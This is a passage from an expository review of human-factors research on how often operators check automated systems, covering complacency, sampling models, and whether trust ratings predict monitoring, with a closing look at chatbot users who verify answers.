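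Researchers need to interpret selectivity alongside the checking rate, because selectivity is zero both for a person who checks everything and for a person who checks nothing. To measure it, they must know which outputs were wrong, which is easy when they planted the errors and very hard in the log of a public chatbot. They also need enough wrong outputs, because with only 10, checking one more of them changes the score by 10 points. In the AutoCAMS test by Bahner and colleagues, the aid gave each participant just one false diagnosis, so a participant's checking rate for wrong diagnoses could only be 0% or 100%. Such an experiment can measure depth well but provides little information about any one person's selectivity.

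### Per what?

Every rate also depends on what the researcher divides by. For example, an invented one-week chatbot log covers three users. Anna got 80 answers in 8 sessions and opened a source for 4 of them, in 2 of the sessions. Ben got 10 answers in 2 sessions and opened no sources. Carla got 10 answers in 5 sessions and opened a source for 6 of them, in 4 of the sessions. Only 40 of the 100 answers had links, with five links each, and nobody opened more than one link per answer.

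| What the researcher calculates | Result |
|---|---|
| Links opened, out of all links shown | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Answers checked, out of all answers | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Average of the three users' own checking rates | 22% |
| Answers checked, out of answers with links | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Sessions with at least one check | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Users who checked at least once | 2 of 3 (67%) |

All six results are correct, so a newspaper could accurately report either that people ignore 95% of the links or that two thirds of users check their chatbot's sources. Dividing by all the answers is the right way to estimate how many unverified answers are in circulation, but it lets a heavy user like Anna dominate the result. Counting users makes more sense for measuring how common the habit is, though anyone who uses the chatbot for long enough will probably open a link eventually. For an inference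 about trust, the answers with links are the best starting point of the six, because a user can show trust by not opening a link only when the answer has one.

In a laboratory study, Manzey and colleagues scored the depth of checking in two ways. The first score was the share of all the readings that could help to check a diagnosis that participants opened, and the second counted only the readings necessary to settle it. Over three 40-minute blocks in which the aid worked properly, the first score fell significantly while the second stayed at about 93.5%. The fall in the first score could suggest growing carelessness, but the steady second score suggests that participants had learned to skip readings they didn't need.

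This also makes it difficult to compare experiments. The 60% that Bahner and colleagues found does not necessarily mean poorer checking than 93.5%, because they divided by the relevant readings, and the simulation and training also differed. The average also depends on the mix of faults. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for faults that took only two readings to check. For the hardest faults, which also required them to try out changes to the system, they completed 91.1% of the steps, so the same people would have scored lower on a test with more of the hard faults.

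Researchers can also make a difference look larger or smaller by choosing whether to count the checks people made or the ones they skipped. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, one group opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and another opened 92.0%, a gap of about 5 percentage points. The same groups skipped 2.6% and 8.0%, so one skipped about three times as many as the other.

### Checking under instruction

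Reichenbach and colleagues told participants that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it. Manzey and colleagues gave a similar warning. Participants in both studies had trained for hours and passed a test, and they received €70. Under these conditions, a score above 90% may reflect obedience more than doubt about the aid.

A warning does not guarantee complete checks. Bahner and colleagues had also warned their students to cross-check, and the students still left out about 40% of the relevant readings. Every group in these experiments received the warning, so we can't tell how much the students would have checked without it, and the warning alone can't explain a difference between the groups. It may well have made the differences smaller, since people who already open 92% of the necessary readings can't improve by more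 than 8 percentage points.

Being watched may have a similar effect. Logging clicks is less intrusive than having an experimenter take notes, but people in a laboratory still know that somebody will look at what they do. Reichenbach and colleagues told all participants to expect five half-hour blocks, including those whose session would end after one, so that nobody could prepare for the final failure. They also waited until the program had stopped before asking which readings people had looked at and what they had seen, because asking earlier might have prompted more careful checks. However, they asked for ratings of trust and reliability before every block, which may have reminded participants to monitor the aid.

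Logs from ordinary use largely avoid these problems, because most people who ask a chatbot about their medicines aren't thinking that researchers might study their clicks. But the researcher has no planted errors or list of necessary readings, and can't stop the session to ask what the person saw.

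## How often should an operator check, and when is checking less complacency?

A log of glances records how often an operator looked at a gauge, but not whether the operator looked often enough. For a single diagnosis, the AutoCAMS researchers could list the readings needed to confirm or reject it. No such list exists for a running system, because a reading that was right a minute ago may now be out of date. Engineers have therefore tried to calculate how long an operator can leave each display unwatched.

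### Twice the bandwidth

The best-known answer comes from John Senders, who studied people watching banks of dials in the 1950s and 1960s. He borrowed the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which communication engineers use to work out how often they must measure a changing signal to reconstruct it. If the signal's *bandwidth*, the highest frequency it contains, is W cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), an observer has to look at least 2W times a second to follow it.

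Suppose the fastest movement of a pointer is a swing back and forth that takes 20 seconds. Its bandwidth is 1/20, or 0.05 Hz, so an operator needs to look at it 0.1 times a second, or once every 10 seconds. An operator who looked only every 20 seconds could find the pointer at the same place in its swing each time and conclude that it wasn't moving.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the rule. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. The dials had bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), following 0.05 + 2.44W, which is a little steeper than the rule requires.

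In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) aimed to verify and extend that result. Five high-school students, each with at least ten hours of training, watched six dials. How often they looked at a dial also rose in a straight line with W, but much less steeply, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The table converts both the rule and this line into seconds between looks.

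| Bandwidth of the dial | Longest gap under the 2W rule | Average gap on the students' line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 17 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| 0.05 Hz | 10 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 0.12 Hz | 4.2 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| 0.20 Hz | 2.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 0.32 Hz | 1.6 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| 0.48 Hz | 1.0 second | 2.1 seconds |

The results support the idea that people look more often at faster dials, and Senders and his co-workers thought they strongly supported the theory. But the students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the rule requires, and at the fastest less than half as often. These departures from the rule are no reason to conclude that the students distrusted slow pointers and trusted fast ones.

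Senders suggested that the students kept forgetting where the slow pointers were and had to look again. Alternatively, they may have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case W looks a second are enough and the 0.05 Hz dial needs a look only every 20 seconds. But people could presumably read speed in the four-dial experiment too, so this can't explain why the two lines differ. The total amount of movement can't explain it either, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments, so the rule requires 2.4 looks a second for either set of dials. The fitted lines imply about 3.1 for the four dials and 1.8 for the six.

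Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, argued that people approach the 2W rule only after hours of practice. A beginner might look at each instrument in turn, going clockwise. Practised observers look more at the instruments whose readings change quickly, and Moray thought they had unconsciously learned how each one tends to behave. He also mentioned Senders's finding that pilots' eye movements agreed better with the theorem than with the pilots' own impressions of where they looked. This is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires that ask people how often they check.

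### Position, movement and effort

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment at Delft University of Technology and found that practice mattered much less than Moray supposed. Their 86 students practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, then watched seven 90-second videos of six moving dials and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. Their looks followed nearly the same line as those of Senders's trained students, with a slope of 0.61 in the first video and 0.68 in the last.

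The Delft students had hardly any time to learn how each dial behaved, so something on the screen must have guided them. The eye tracker recorded their gaze in sync with the pointers' movements, which Senders's equipment couldn't do. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast movement also drew their eyes. They adjusted their checking to the pointers' position and speed, whereas the simplest reading of the 2W rule assumes that people sample each dial at a fixed rate.

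*On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reviews three models from Senders's doctoral thesis. In the periodic model, an observer looks at each dial at regular intervals. In the random constrained model, the observer looks at random, but more often at some dials than at others. In the conditional model, the next look depends on what the observer saw last time. The observer looks again sooner at a pointer that was close to its limit than at one that was far from it.

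The students could adjust in this way partly because they noticed movement in their peripheral vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, showed 33 students the same videos, shortened to a minute, with and without a window that followed the student's gaze and hid everything except the dial they were looking at. The slope fell from 0.47 with the full view to about 0.10 with the window, so students looked at fast dials hardly more often than slow ones. They also caught fewer threshold crossings, 31% instead of 47%. Students might have learned to do without peripheral vision if they had practised for hours with one arrangement of dials, but the arrangement changed from video to video.

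Peripheral vision also makes a count of looks harder to interpret. In Eisma and colleagues' pilot test with larger dials and clearer thresholds, one participant could do the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen, so an eye tracker would have recorded no looks at any dial.

The position of a dial also affected how often people looked at it. The slope was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 when they were in the corners. People looked at the slowest dial about 0.13 times a second when it was in a corner and 0.25 times a second when it was in the middle. A researcher who used looks as a measure of trust might mistakenly conclude that moving a dial to the middle made people trust it less.

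All these influences appear in SEEV, a widely used model of visual attention by Christopher Wickens and colleagues. The name stands for *salience*, how much something stands out; *effort*, how far the eyes or head must move; *expectancy*, how often the observer expects something to happen there; and *value*, how much it matters to see it. Trust is not one of the four, but it could act through expectancy, since an operator who trusts the pump controller expects little to happen on its gauge.

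Inferring a state of mind from glance counts was a problem before research on trust in automation began. In 1950 Fitts, Jones and Milton reported where 40 pilots looked during landings, and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often because their pointers moved faster. Nobody could test this, because Fitts and his colleagues had not recorded the pointers' movements.

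The 2W rule is also difficult to use for judging how people monitor automation. A good controller keeps the flow of milk almost constant, so the bandwidth of the gauge is close to zero and the rule requires hardly any looks. But the operator is watching for a blockage, which is not part of the normal signal. To set a standard for her checking, an engineer has to know how quickly a failure could develop, how long it would stay visible and what harm it would do in the meantime.

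### Catching what the automation misses

Experiments on complacency began by measuring whether people caught automation failures, rather than how often they checked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants steered to keep a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the system missed.

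The automation caught about 88% of malfunctions for some participants and a little over half for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation stayed at one level, high or low, caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues took people's poor detection of malfunctions when the automation's reliability was constant as evidence of complacency. If they were right, automation can produce complacency without a good record, since people did badly even when it missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Its steady behaviour may have been enough to make them stop wondering about it.

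In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the malfunctions very efficiently however reliable the automation was. The poor results in the first experiment therefore weren't due to gauges that were too hard to read. But the second experiment doesn't show that workload alone was responsible. A person with no other task gives up nothing by watching the gauges, so she may watch them even if she trusts the automation completely. Trust can affect how much she watches them only when she has something else to do.

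Most real equipment is much more reliable than automation that misses several malfunctions in half an hour. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a session, which is closer to the situation of a pilot who may wait years for an autopilot to fail. When participants had several tasks to do, only about half noticed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

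### An ideal operator can miss a failure

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this use of missed failures in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even one who follows the best possible schedule will, through no fault of their own, miss a failure that begins and ends while they are looking at another display. To show complacency, a researcher must therefore work out the best rate of looking and show that the operator looked less often.

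In a 2003 paper, Moray called operators *complacent* if they check less often than the best rate, *sceptical* if they check more often, and *eutactic* if they check at about the best rate. He coined "eutactic" from Greek roots to mean well-adjusted.

Suppose the best schedule for a whole control panel lets the operator look at one gauge every 20 seconds, and a failure shows on that gauge for 10 seconds before the pointer returns to normal. If the failure can start at any moment, half of all failures will begin and end between looks. The next table compares three operators who look at regular intervals.

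| Operator | Gap between looks | Looks per hour | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 40 seconds | 90 | 25% |
| Eutactic | 20 seconds | 180 | 50% |
| Sceptical | 5 seconds | 720 | 100% |

The sceptical operator has a perfect score, but she makes 540 extra looks an hour that she could otherwise spend on other displays. If the eutactic operator looked at random moments, still once every 20 seconds on average, he would miss about 61% of the failures, because some gaps between his looks would be much longer than others.

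By the same arithmetic, a single failure can reveal little about whether a particular operator is complacent. The complacent operator misses it 75% of the time and the eutactic operator 50% of the time, so the complacent operator is only one and a half times as likely to miss it. A researcher who labelled everyone who missed the failure complacent would therefore mislabel many eutactic operators.

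It also leaves the 1993 result open to different readings. If the malfunctions were visible for 10 seconds and people looked at regular intervals, a detection rate of 33% corresponds to looking about every 30 seconds, and a rate of 82% to looking about every 12 seconds. The groups probably watched the gauges differently. But if the best interval between looks was 10 seconds, both groups looked too rarely. If it was 30 seconds, the 33% group looked as often as it should and the 82% group was sceptical.

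The objection is strongest for failures that soon disappear. A blocked pump, by contrast, stays blocked, so an operator who looks at the flow gauge every 20 seconds will find the blockage within 20 seconds. If she misses it for half an hour, she either wasn't keeping to that schedule or didn't understand what she saw. The *Royal Majesty* was off course for more than a day, so nobody needs to calculate an exact optimum to judge that the crew too rarely compared the ship's position with an independent source.

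### Putting a cost on each look

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard for the kind of flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues had used. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The best strategy has the lowest penalty, and the penalty for a participant's actual looking shows how far she was from it.

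They found that the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This is surprising, because a more reliable system would seem to need less watching.

A simplified calculation, which is not Bagheri and Jamieson's own, shows how such a result can arise. Let c be the cost of one look, including the work it interrupts, and L the loss from a missed malfunction. The automation misses λ malfunctions per second, and each stays visible for d seconds. If the operator looks every T seconds, and T is longer than d, she misses a share 1 − d/T of them. Her cost per second is

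C = c/T + λL(1 − d/T) = λL + (c − λLd)/T

If c is smaller than λLd, the operator benefits from shortening the gap T until it equals d. She then catches every malfunction, so checking more often would be a waste. If c is larger than λLd, she does best not to check at all. A change in reliability can change which of these two strategies is best, but it never makes an intermediate gap best.

Suppose each malfunction is visible for 10 seconds. An operator whose automation misses two malfunctions every ten minutes should look every 10 seconds if missing a malfunction herself is more than 30 times as bad as looking once. An operator whose automation misses seven should do the same if missing one is more than about nine times as bad as looking. If it is 50 times as bad, both operators should look equally often, although one has a much better system.

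The result changes when failures last until someone finds them. Moray mentions earlier work by Thomas Sheridan, who showed that there is a best interval between looks if each look has a cost and the observer can extrapolate from what she sees. In a simple version for the dairy, a blockage does k dollars of harm per hour until the operator notices it, which takes half a gap on average. Her cost per hour is c/T + λkT/2, with T now in hours and λ the number of blockages per hour, and it is lowest when

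T = √(2c/λk)

Suppose a look costs the operator 25 cents of working time, a blockage spoils $12 worth of milk a minute, and once every 10 hours the controller fails to report a blockage. She should look every 5 minutes. If a better controller fails to report one only every 40 hours, she should look every 10 minutes. In this case, she is right to trust the better controller more and check it half as often.

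Bagheri and Jamieson's result means that researchers can't assume that operators should always look at better automation less often, or that two groups who look equally often must have ignored a difference in reliability. It does not mean that reliability is irrelevant to monitoring in general.

When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to previously reported data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which is consistent with the 1993 conclusion. But these participants became more efficient over the course of the experiment, whereas complacency should make people monitor less well as they get used to automation that works. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the change did not fit the explanation that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

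The improvement is good evidence against growing complacency, but weaker evidence against complacency in Moray's sense, because people can improve and still look less often than they should. They may just have been learning to handle three tasks at once. A cost score also combines the errors of looking too often and looking too seldom, so only the rates of looking can show which error an operator made.

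### A standard short of the optimum

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey largely accepted that complacency must be judged against a standard. They found three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring is less frequent than some standard or optimum requires, and system performance observably suffers. But they noted that a true optimum is hard to calculate except in simple tasks, so requiring one would make it impossible to study complacency in most real control rooms.

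One alternative standard is how well people catch the same malfunctions without automation. It is easy to measure but questionable, since people install automation partly so that they can watch less. The AutoCAMS list of necessary readings is a better standard, but only for checking a diagnosis.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. One could call this overload. They answer that people tend to shift attention away from the automated task and towards the manual ones. But a person with too much to do has to neglect something. If she keeps steering and neglects the gauges, one reason may be that she trusts the automation, and another may be that nobody else will steer.

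### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Other critics reject the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that complacency is one of several popular notions that seem to explain accidents but only rename them. They add that such notions cannot be falsified, because an investigator who knows that a crew missed something can always call the crew complacent. They also argue that people apply these notions too broadly, in settings where nobody has tested them.

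Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with an article defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific constructs. They argued that researchers can define and measure such constructs separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and can make predictions that might turn out to be false. The same argument supports treating complacency as a scientific construct. An eye tracker can record where people look before anything fails, and the 1993 experiment could have found that constant reliability made no difference.

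Dekker and Hollnagel's objection about falsification is convincing when the missed failure is the only evidence of complacency. The explanation is then circular, because the investigator infers complacency from the missed failure and then uses it to explain that failure. The 1993 experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing groups, but its evidence of poor watching is still poor detection. A researcher can avoid the circle by stating a standard in advance and recording looks independently of failures, because the record may show that the operator met the standard and still missed the failure.

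Their first objection, that the definition describes behaviour without explaining it, is harder to answer. "She looked every 40 seconds and should have looked every 20" is testable, but it leaves out why she looked too rarely. The crew of the L-1011 near Miami watched their altitude less than any reasonable standard requires, so by this definition they were complacent, even if the light bulb took all their attention and trust in the autopilot had no effect.

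## Do people who report more trust check less?

Trust is one possible reason why an operator looks at a display too rarely. If it is a common reason, people who report more trust should check less. Researchers have compared trust ratings with behaviour in simulations of a dairy, a cockpit and an airport checkpoint, and more recently among chatbot users. Their results conflict. Several studies measured something other than checking, and comparing different people can give a different answer from following one person over time.

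### The milk pasteuriser

The best-known evidence for the expected relation comes from *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), which reports two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and describes how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, while cooler milk goes back to the vat and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave the pump on automatic.

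Muir and Moray measured trust with a questionnaire. Operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to that component's other functions, but not to other equipment in the plant. A researcher who wants to relate trust to checks of the pump should therefore ask about trust in the pump, because an operator's trust in the heater may be quite different.

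Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, reports that operators in Muir and Moray's first experiment strongly preferred to run the pump by hand. In the second, Muir and Moray imposed a small penalty for manual control, so that operators had some reason to use the automation when it worked. Trust and time in automatic mode then had a correlation of .71. A correlation, written r, is 1 when two measures rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

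Muir and Moray also reported an inverse relationship between trust and monitoring. Operators checked the status of the automatic pump more often when it had a higher fault rate. The faults may have made them distrust the pump and therefore check it more, but the same relationship would also appear if they were just responding to each fault as it happened and gave the pump a lower trust rating afterwards.

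### What the replications tested

FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of Muir and Moray's study in its online atlas of replications. FORRT records the outcome of this replication, published by Lee and colleagues in 2021, as "failed", but the replication concerned a different part of the study, not the monitoring result.

Muir had proposed that trust in a machine grows in the same order as trust between people. It would rest first on *predictability* (whether the machine behaves consistently), then on *dependability* (whether people can count on it to do its job), and finally on *faith* that it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen. In the 1996 experiments, the order was roughly reversed. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and later predictability.

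In a thesis, Jieun Lee tried to reproduce this with 12 male students in Japan. The students ran nine versions of the plant, in which the pump, its display or both could have constant or random errors. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, from the first encounter with the automatic pump to the end of the experiment. In a further study with engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor at the start. Long and colleagues published another replication in 2022, which also contradicted the 1996 account of how trust develops.

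None of this counts against the monitoring result, because nobody in this line of work appears to have repeated that comparison. In the 12-student study, Jieun Lee recorded how much milk the students pasteurised, how often they adjusted the pump by hand and how long they left it on automatic, but not how often they looked at the pump. The conclusions of the later replications were also about how trust develops.

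The thesis reports a correlation of −.48 between trust and the number of manual pump adjustments, so students intervened less when they trusted the pump more. This does not test whether they also checked it less, because adjusting the pump means running it by hand, and a student who leaves it on automatic may watch it closely or ignore it. The correlation also pools 324 observations from only nine students, after Jieun Lee removed three whose plants had crashed. Three of the nine used only manual control and three used only automatic. The automatic group made no manual adjustments however much their trust rose or fell, so part of the correlation probably reflects differences between a few students.

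### When reliability changes both

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In both, people trusted more reliable systems more and were worse at detecting their failures. Detection also got worse when the displays were harder to monitor and as people gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation behind this work, found that operators who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall.

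Bailey and Scerbo found a direct inverse relation between trust and monitoring only when they pooled the two experiments, so these results support the inference from checking to trust less strongly than they first appear to. Pooling doubles the number of people, which may reveal a relation too weak to show up among a few dozen. But if one experiment produced both higher trust and poorer detection, perhaps because its task was different, the pooled data would show an inverse relation even if trust and detection were unrelated within each experiment.

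Bagheri and Jamieson compared trust with monitoring in 2004. Participants' monitoring differed with the automation's reliability, but the study found no matching difference in trust. If trust had caused the difference in monitoring, the trust ratings should have differed too, unless they were too crude to show it.

Reliability can affect trust and monitoring separately. An operator who never sees a fault on a gauge learns that looking at it gains her little, as the expectancy component of the SEEV model implies. She may also come to trust the system. Her trust and her monitoring then change together, although nobody has shown that one causes the other. To separate them, researchers would have to change people's trust without changing what the gauges show, for instance by telling two groups different things about an identical system, and then count how often each group looks at the gauges.

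Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, measured looking rather than detection. They combined three experiments in which an eye tracker recorded how often people looked at an automated system-monitoring task. They also separated three kinds of trust that John Lee and Neville Moray had proposed in 1992. *Performance-based* trust concerns how well the automation does its job, *process-based* trust how it works, and *purpose-based* trust what its designers made it for. People with more performance-based trust looked at the automation less, but the researchers found no such correlation for the other two kinds.

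That pattern makes sense if people skip checks because they expect to find nothing wrong. A pilot may understand how a fuel monitor works, and believe its makers meant well, and still expect it to miss a leak now and then. But the pattern should be treated with caution, because Sato and colleagues had already noticed signs of a negative relation in their earlier experiments. The combined analysis estimated the size of that relation, so it is a weaker test than fresh data would have been. Also, finding a correlation for one kind of trust but not for another doesn't show that the two correlations differ. They could be, say, −.30 and −.20, with only the first strong enough to detect.

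### Disagreeing with a weapons detector

In Drzakowski's thesis, a larger study, 253 undergraduates spent 20 minutes looking for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with help from an automatic weapons detector. They earned 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. For some students, the detector was right 85% of the time and never broke down. For the others, it was right 65% of the time and sometimes showed an error message instead of a recommendation.

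About half the students could choose whether to use the detector, and those who trusted it more used it more. The other 124 had to use it on every bag, and Drzakowski based her analysis of monitoring on them. The abstract reports that trust had a positive effect on monitoring, but the coefficients in the results are negative. Students whose trust after the task was one standard deviation above average disagreed with the detector about half a standard deviation less than average (standardised coefficient −.54). When Drzakowski counted only disagreements when the detector was wrong, the coefficient was −.36. If disagreement counts as monitoring, the thesis belongs with the studies that found that people who trusted more monitored less.

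Agreement with the detector is a doubtful measure of checking. The X-ray image stayed on the screen while the detector worked, and as Drzakowski remarks, the students had little else to do but look at it. A student could study every bag carefully and still agree with the detector nearly every time, especially if it was usually right, or could disagree at random without studying anything.

Differences in the detectors' accuracy can also distort the relationship between trust and disagreement. A student who ignored the detector completely and judged every bag correctly would disagree with 35% of the poor detector's recommendations but only 15% of the good one's. If she also noticed how often each detector was wrong, she would trust the good one more. Her data would then show higher trust alongside less disagreement, even though she examined every bag equally closely. The second measure avoids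 much of this distortion because it covers only the detector's mistakes, which may be why its coefficient is smaller.

Only the trust ratings students gave after the task significantly predicted disagreement. The ratings they gave before it, following a one-minute demonstration of the detector, did not significantly predict either kind of disagreement (the coefficients were −.12 and −.15). The later ratings may be partly a result of the disagreements, since a student who has just overruled the detector forty times has good reason to report that she doesn't trust it much. Early trust may also have been too provisional to matter, since trust before and after the task had a correlation of only .35 in this group.

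### Can a questionnaire pick out poor monitors?

If trust in a particular system depends so much on recent experience, a more stable trait might predict checking better. Scales of *complacency potential*, which ask people about automation in general, were developed in that hope. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first in 1993, the 20-item scale with the question about cash machines. In one subgroup of their participants, higher scores went with poorer monitoring, with a correlation of −.42. Scores would then account for about 18% of the variation in monitoring within that subgroup (.42 squared). This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it, because a researcher who looks at several subgroups has several chances of finding a correlation by luck.

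Later results with the scale were mixed. MITRE describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while managing fuel and steering by hand, in two 40-minute sessions on consecutive days. Those with high complacency potential were worse at both monitoring and steering. The worse steering is hard to explain by trust, because people who neglect the gauges because they trust the automation should have more attention left for steering.

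In the same experiment, complacency scores correlated at .71 with a questionnaire about everyday mental lapses, such as forgetting why one walked into a room, and at .60 with a measure of how easily people get bored. The scale may have identified people who struggle to concentrate on anything for 40 minutes, whatever they think of machines.

Drzakowski gave her students the 1993 scale before the baggage task. Higher scorers trusted the weapons detector somewhat more at first (r = .23), but this correlation had disappeared by the end of the task. Scores didn't predict disagreement with the detector (r = .00 for all disagreements and −.06 for correct ones). She suggests that 20 minutes with one real system may have replaced the students' earlier general opinions. She points out that they had only one task, whereas earlier researchers had found complacency when people had to do several tasks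 at once. The scale's items also correlated rather weakly with one another in her sample, which would weaken any correlation with behaviour.

*Automation-induced complacency potential*, by Merritt and colleagues, replaced the old items with ten new ones, which they gave to 475 people online. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten one's workload and the other about attitudes to monitoring it. Only the monitoring items predicted complacency, with a correlation of −.42, which matches the 1993 figure by coincidence. Singh and colleagues related scores to how people monitored, whereas Merritt and colleagues related them to *hypothetical* complacency, meaning what people thought they would do in an imagined situation.

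People who say that automation needs watching also say that they would watch it. The finding more relevant to the link between trust and checking is that the monitoring items measured something distinct from a general tendency to trust. For example, a trusting engineer who believes in double-checking everything would score high on both trust and monitoring. People's views on whether they ought to check may therefore influence checking separately from trust.

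### Comparing people, or following one person

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the wider literature on trust and behaviour in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They found that the average correlation across people between trust and dependence (reliance) was quite low, so people who trusted automation more didn't necessarily depend on it more.

In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised both trust ratings and dependence, but it raised trust ratings twice as much. For example, an improvement that added 10 points to trust on a 100-point scale would add roughly 5 points to dependence on a comparable scale. A researcher who judged trust from behaviour alone would underestimate how much people's opinion of the system had changed.

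Dependence is not the same as checking, but the low correlation is still a reason for caution about ranking people's trust by their behaviour. The correlation may be low partly because participants in an experiment often all use the same system for the same short time. Their trust may therefore not differ much, and small differences in trust are hard to relate to behaviour.

The correlation between trust and checking across people may be low for a more basic reason, even if trust strongly affects how often each person checks. Suppose four operators at a dairy use the same automatic pump controller. Each week for three weeks, they rate their trust in it out of 10, and an eye tracker counts how many times an hour they look at the flow gauge.

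| Operator | Week with many faults | Ordinary week | Week with no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Trust 3, 24 looks | Trust 4, 20 looks | Trust 5, 16 looks |
| Idris | Trust 3, 14 looks | Trust 4, 10 looks | Trust 5, 6 looks |
| Lucia | Trust 6, 24 looks | Trust 7, 20 looks | Trust 8, 16 looks |
| Marek | Trust 6, 14 looks | Trust 7, 10 looks | Trust 8, 6 looks |

Each operator looks four fewer times per hour when their trust rises by a point, so the correlation between trust and looking within each person is −1. But a researcher who compares the four operators in any single week will find a correlation of exactly 0. Hana and Idris report the same low trust, but one looks much more often than the other. Lucia and Marek report the same high trust, and their rates of looking differ by just as much.

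The steady differences between operators could have many causes. Hana and Lucia may sit beside the gauge, or may have trained under a supervisor who insisted on frequent looks. Lucia may also hold the same opinion as Hana but rate it 7 where Hana rates it 4, because people use rating scales differently. These causes don't affect a comparison of Hana with herself, since her desk, her training and her way of using the scale stay the same from week to week.

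Pooling all 12 pairs of numbers gives a correlation of −.26, but this mixes the operators' individual behaviour with the differences between them, so it doesn't measure either one. Jieun Lee's −.48 has the same problem because it pools repeated runs by the same nine students.

Trust does change within a person. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a 2021 paper on how people's trust changes from moment to moment, summarises earlier findings that trust rises after an automated system succeeds and falls after it fails, with failures having a much stronger effect. Muir and Moray's operators, who checked a pump more when it had more faults, may have behaved like the four in the dairy. If so, their result is compatible with a low correlation across people.

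A comparison within one person removes the influence of stable differences between people, but it doesn't show what caused the change. In the table, faults could have made the operators both less trusting and more watchful, without their trust affecting how often they looked. If Hana's looks drop from 20 to 16 an hour while her workload and equipment stay the same, it is reasonable to guess that her trust has risen. Idris's rate of 10 looks an hour is poor evidence that he trusts the controller more than Hana does, because stable differences between them could explain the gap.

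### Chatbot users who double-check

Writers on chatbots often assume a link between trust and checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verify AI-generated content. The paper treats such figures as a sign that many users trust the output by default, but workload or low stakes could also explain them.

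Other researchers are more careful about inferring behaviour from trust ratings. *Usable Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, reports how far 63 people said they would trust its summaries without further human checking. The researchers decline to treat high ratings as evidence that anyone would actually skip the checks. A question like theirs also can't test whether people who report more trust check less, because it asks about trust and checking together.

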